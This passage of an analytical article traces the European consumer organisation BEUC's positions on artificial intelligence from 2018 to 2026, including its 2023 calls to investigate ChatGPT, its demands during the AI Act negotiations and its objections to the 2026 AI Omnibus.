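Critics often say that the Commission pays EU-funded advocacy groups to demand the laws it already wants to propose. The bank dispute partly supports this criticism. Finance Watch began with a request from politicians, and its supporters then supplied most of the replies in favour of a reform that the Commission was preparing. Frau-Meigs's point that platform money can make academics reluctant to criticise Google also applies to BEUC. It receives a large part of its income from the EU, which could presumably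 make it reluctant to criticise the Commission.

Lobbying budgets support BEUC's answer that it needs public money to stand up to richer corporate lobbies. According to openDemocracy, Facebook spent at least €3.5 million on Brussels lobbying in 2018, and Google spent more than €6 million, not much less than BEUC's entire income in 2024. Goyens's vote against the disinformation report shows that the grant did not prevent open disagreement, although it may have had a subtler influence on which subjects BEUC pursued.

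## Artificial intelligence at BEUC under Goyens

BEUC published a position paper on AI, *Automated decision making and artificial intelligence*, in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. But Goyens said little about AI in public. Her known statements come from three press releases in 2020 and 2021, and her deputy, Ursula Pachl, usually spoke for BEUC on the subject.

### Two expert groups

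In 2020 Goyens sat on a Commission sub-group on "Artificial Intelligence, Connected Products and other new Challenges in Product Safety", according to her speaker biography on the OECD's events website. The sub-group's title suggests that it dealt with problems like that of the Cayla doll, whose software made it dangerous. Her contribution to the group is unknown.

Pachl represented BEUC on a body with a wider remit, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. Principles for Data Economy's short biography *Ursula Pachl* describes her as leading BEUC's work on digital policy, consumer rights and enforcement. Speaking about AI was therefore part of her job, so her prominence does not show that Goyens was uninterested.

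### What Goyens said, 2020 and 2021

On 19 February 2020 the Commission presented its first plans for AI rules, along with a data strategy. Goyens responded in BEUC's *Europe’s digital future must benefit consumers* (2020) that Europe needed "binding and enforceable rules" so that people could understand how companies used AI and trust that they were protected if something went wrong. She wanted carmakers to share vehicle data with companies offering new transport services, but thought only consumers should decide what happened to their personal data.

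She also predicted that without such safeguards, consumers "will not take up these new services and products". This proved wrong, as three years later Pachl was worried about the "massive take-up" of ChatGPT, which had happened without any of the new rules.

In late 2019, consumer groups in nine EU countries carried out a poll on AI. According to BEUC's *Survey* (2020), 91% of respondents expected AI to help predict traffic accidents and 87% expected it to help predict health problems. Only a fifth thought that current rules protected them from harm, and more than two thirds wanted a right to refuse automated decisions. Commenting on the poll in September 2020, Goyens concluded that existing consumer, privacy and liability rules were "simply not fit for purpose".

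Chivot criticized the survey in *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes stricter technology rules. BEUC had asked people whether automated services had served them badly, but not whether human staff had. It had also asked whether they wanted to refuse automated decisions, but not whether they would pay more for a human one. About 40% reported bad service from automated customer support, although only about 15% had used it. Both figures could be right if BEUC calculated the first among users only, but outsiders could not check because it did not publish the full results. These are good objections to using the poll as evidence that AI serves people worse, but they are weaker against Goyens's narrower point that many people distrusted AI.

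Her most detailed comments came on 21 April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft applied most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Goyens said in BEUC's *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) that the draft "misses the mark". She gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to set a customer's premium. She wanted strict oversight of such systems and a way for the customer to find out how the insurer reached its decision and to contest it. She also thought people should have enforceable rights whatever a product's risk category.

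After that, she wrote publicly about other subjects. *All posts by Monique Goyens*, a page on BEUC's blog, lists ten posts from October 2021 to September 2024, none with a title about AI. Half are about cars or energy.

### The ChatGPT letters of 2023

BEUC's first AI dispute of 2023 concerned a "joint roadmap" from the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials. In February, BEUC and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) asked policymakers to ensure that the roadmap did not interfere with AI regulation on either side (BEUC's *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU's artificial intelligence regulation* (2023)). The AI Act was still under negotiation, so a transatlantic understanding could have influenced its contents. Goyens was TACD's EU co-chair, but this was the two organisations' joint position, not a personal statement.

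On 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial deployment of OpenAI's GPT models until safeguards were in place. BEUC supported the group's concerns the same day. In BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), Pachl called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots immediately, but she did not ask them to suspend the service.

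In April BEUC wrote to two EU networks of national authorities, the CPC network for consumer protection and the CSN network for product safety. *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*, a Reuters report by Foo, quotes the letter to the CPC network and names Pachl as its author. It does not name the signatory of the CSN letter, who may also have been Pachl. BEUC's main concern was that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, which can mislead consumers and lead to deceptive advertising. It considered children and young people especially vulnerable.

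On 20 June national consumer groups asked their own authorities to investigate, timing the call to coincide with "Ghost in the machine", a Norwegian Consumer Council report on the harms of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request). The report warned, for example, that a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice or use emotional language to push people into buying something. It also found that image generators sexualised women, especially women of colour, far more often than men.

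Accounts of the June call differ on how many countries took part. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) gives 14 European countries but lists 14 organisations from 13 countries, including two from Greece. BEUC may also have counted France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action with an online article. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* gives the right number, but three of the countries, Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway, are not in the EU.

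Pachl again spoke for BEUC. TACD wrote to President Biden the same day, and MediaPost's *Watchdog Seeks Ban On 'Harmful' Uses Of AI* names one signatory, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council.

### Why BEUC did not want to wait for the AI Act

BEUC argued that authorities could act under existing laws. Consumer law banned misleading commercial practices, and safety law covered dangerous products. Data protection law required a legal basis for using personal data, including data that developers collected from the internet to train AI. "These laws apply to all products and services, be they AI-powered or not," Pachl said in June.

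This is harder to reconcile with Goyens's 2020 verdict that the existing rules were not fit for purpose. Both can be true, because a law may apply to a chatbot and still deal with it badly. For example, EU law on unfair practices governs conduct that affects what consumers buy. It clearly covers a chatbot that invents a discount, but much less clearly one that gives wrong medical advice to somebody who is not buying anything.

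Pachl was right about the delay, however. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025, more than two years after her first call. Most of the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

BEUC's concerns were mainly about harm that consumers could already suffer, such as deception, discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. The day before its March call, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on more powerful AI for six months. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* that the letter focused more on future systems that might exceed human intelligence. When Pachl said that public authorities "must reassert control" over AI systems, she was asking for public scrutiny and enforcement of the law. Neither she nor Goyens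 is known to have campaigned on the risk that advanced AI might escape human control.

### What the authorities did

Data protection authorities acted first. At the end of March, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, too early for BEUC's letters to have influenced it. It let the service resume after OpenAI made changes, including some on parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, according to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023). On 13 April the French authority announced that it was examining five complaints about ChatGPT, one of them from a member of parliament (Blocman, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, 2023). The Spanish authority also opened an investigation, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

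The German technology lawyer Niko Härting had told Meyer that there was "no chance" that EU-level regulators would act while the AI Act was under negotiation. He was too pessimistic about coordination, as the task force shows, although the investigations remained national. BEUC probably had little influence on them. Its April letters went to the consumer and safety networks, and neither network is known to have opened a joint case against OpenAI in response.

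### BEUC's demands and the December 2023 deal

While BEUC pressed the authorities to use existing law, it also tried to strengthen the AI Act. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission began their final negotiations in mid-2023, and a major dispute was over who would decide whether a system was high-risk. The Commission's draft had treated every use on its list as high-risk, but later versions let companies exempt systems they judged to pose no significant risk. BEUC wanted to restore the Commission's approach (Mangin, in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*), and it joined more than 100 civil society groups in an open letter against the exemption.

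BEUC also wanted specific rules for generative AI that applied regardless of its use. These would have required companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short version for consumers, and to keep a system off the market if they could not reduce the risks they had found. In October BEUC warned that the emerging compromise might properly regulate only generative AI from very large companies.

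The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023:

| Subject | What BEUC wanted | What the deal provided |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk classification | Protection beyond the high-risk list, and no self-exemption | Strict duties mainly for high-risk systems; companies could exempt their own systems but had to register them |
| Consumer rights | A right to contest decisions, a complaints procedure and collective redress | Complaints to a public authority, and collective redress for mass harm |
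| General-purpose models | Specific rules and independent checks | Some transparency duties, but no compulsory independent audit |

Pachl called the result "underwhelming" in BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). She was pleased with the ban on social scoring and with consumers' ability to sue as a group, but thought the law relied too much on companies' goodwill. BEUC particularly objected that most virtual assistants and AI toys would not be subject to the strict duties, and that the models behind systems like ChatGPT would not need an independent audit.

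The outcome looks better when judged by Goyens's 2021 statement. The final Act classifies AI used to price life and health insurance as high-risk, and it lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions made with AI. These provisions cover much of her insurance example. The Act did not create the general set of rights she wanted for every AI product. Her criticism is not proof that she caused the changes, since the Parliament had its own reasons to strengthen the text.

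### Reyna's priorities and the case for looser rules

Pachl left at the end of April 2024, after more than 26 years at BEUC. Agustín Reyna, who took over from Goyens that June, told Armangau and Kroet that his main concern about AI was everyday consumer products that the AI Act did not cover. Consumer law would apply to them, but legislators had not written it with AI in mind. He was also following a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

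By then many governments thought the EU had regulated too much. Businesses complained that overlapping rules and red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. Its most important change to the AI Act was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

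The best argument for a delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies were supposed to follow them to show that a high-risk system was safe, and without them a small company could spend a lot on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. Speaking for the governments, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, argued that the reform would give companies legal certainty and help innovation (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought that the changes did not go far enough, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and postponing the duties only delays the problem.

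### BEUC's objections to the AI Omnibus

BEUC responded in February 2026 with *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI*. It argued that the companies asking for a delay were largely responsible for the late standards, and that dominant companies from outside Europe would benefit most. Even if that is true, it does not help a small European company that had no part in writing the standards. BEUC's fallback demand, that any delay should have a fixed end, was more reasonable. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when it judged that the standards and other compliance tools were ready.

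BEUC had a stronger case in defending the public register. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had exempted from the high-risk rules. Companies would still have had to document their reasons internally, so publishing basic information would have added little work. Without the register, outsiders could not see how often companies used the exemption or whether they abused it.

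BEUC also opposed extending concessions for small businesses to companies with up to 750 employees, since a company of that size can run a credit-scoring system that affects many people. It objected to making public authorities, instead of companies, responsible for promoting staff knowledge of AI.

BEUC's position on bias was weaker. The proposal allowed more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check whether their systems discriminate. BEUC feared companies would reuse the data for other purposes and wanted to limit the practice to exceptional cases. But it is hard to tell whether a lender's system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it. BEUC replied that other methods can find bias without such data, but as an example it cited a paper on algorithmic trading, which is very different from consumer lending.

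In March the Parliament proposed to move many AI products out of the Act's direct scope and leave them to the safety laws for each sector. Reyna warned in BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) that this could remove toys, smartwatches and medical devices from the strictest rules. BEUC had complained in 2023 that the Act left AI toys "basically unregulated". The Act's high-risk rules cover only some toys, so BEUC could consistently consider that protection inadequate and still defend it.

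When the Parliament wanted to ban AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, BEUC asked in April for a careful assessment, because a broad ban might also make open-source general-purpose models illegal.

### The law of July 2026 and what is still open

Negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026, and BEUC got part of what it wanted. The delay has fixed dates, the register remains in reduced form, and toys and medical devices stay within the Act. But machinery is now mainly subject to its own safety law, larger companies receive some of the small-business concessions, and the Commission can later limit the Act's requirements for some products. In BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), Reyna said the deal created "dangerous loopholes and confusion for both businesses and consumers".

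The Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC welcomed the ban as an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people had used to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children.

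Legislators are still considering the part of the Digital Omnibus that would change data protection law. BEUC's main objection is that it would let companies train AI on personal data without consent, based on their own "legitimate interest". On 19 November 2026, a coalition that included the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)).

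Reyna has also been working on the gap he described in 2024. He supported the Digital Fairness Act in BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published on 10 November 2026, the day before the Commission was due to propose the act. The act would restrict manipulative website design, addictive features and unfair personalised pricing, whether or not a company uses AI for them.
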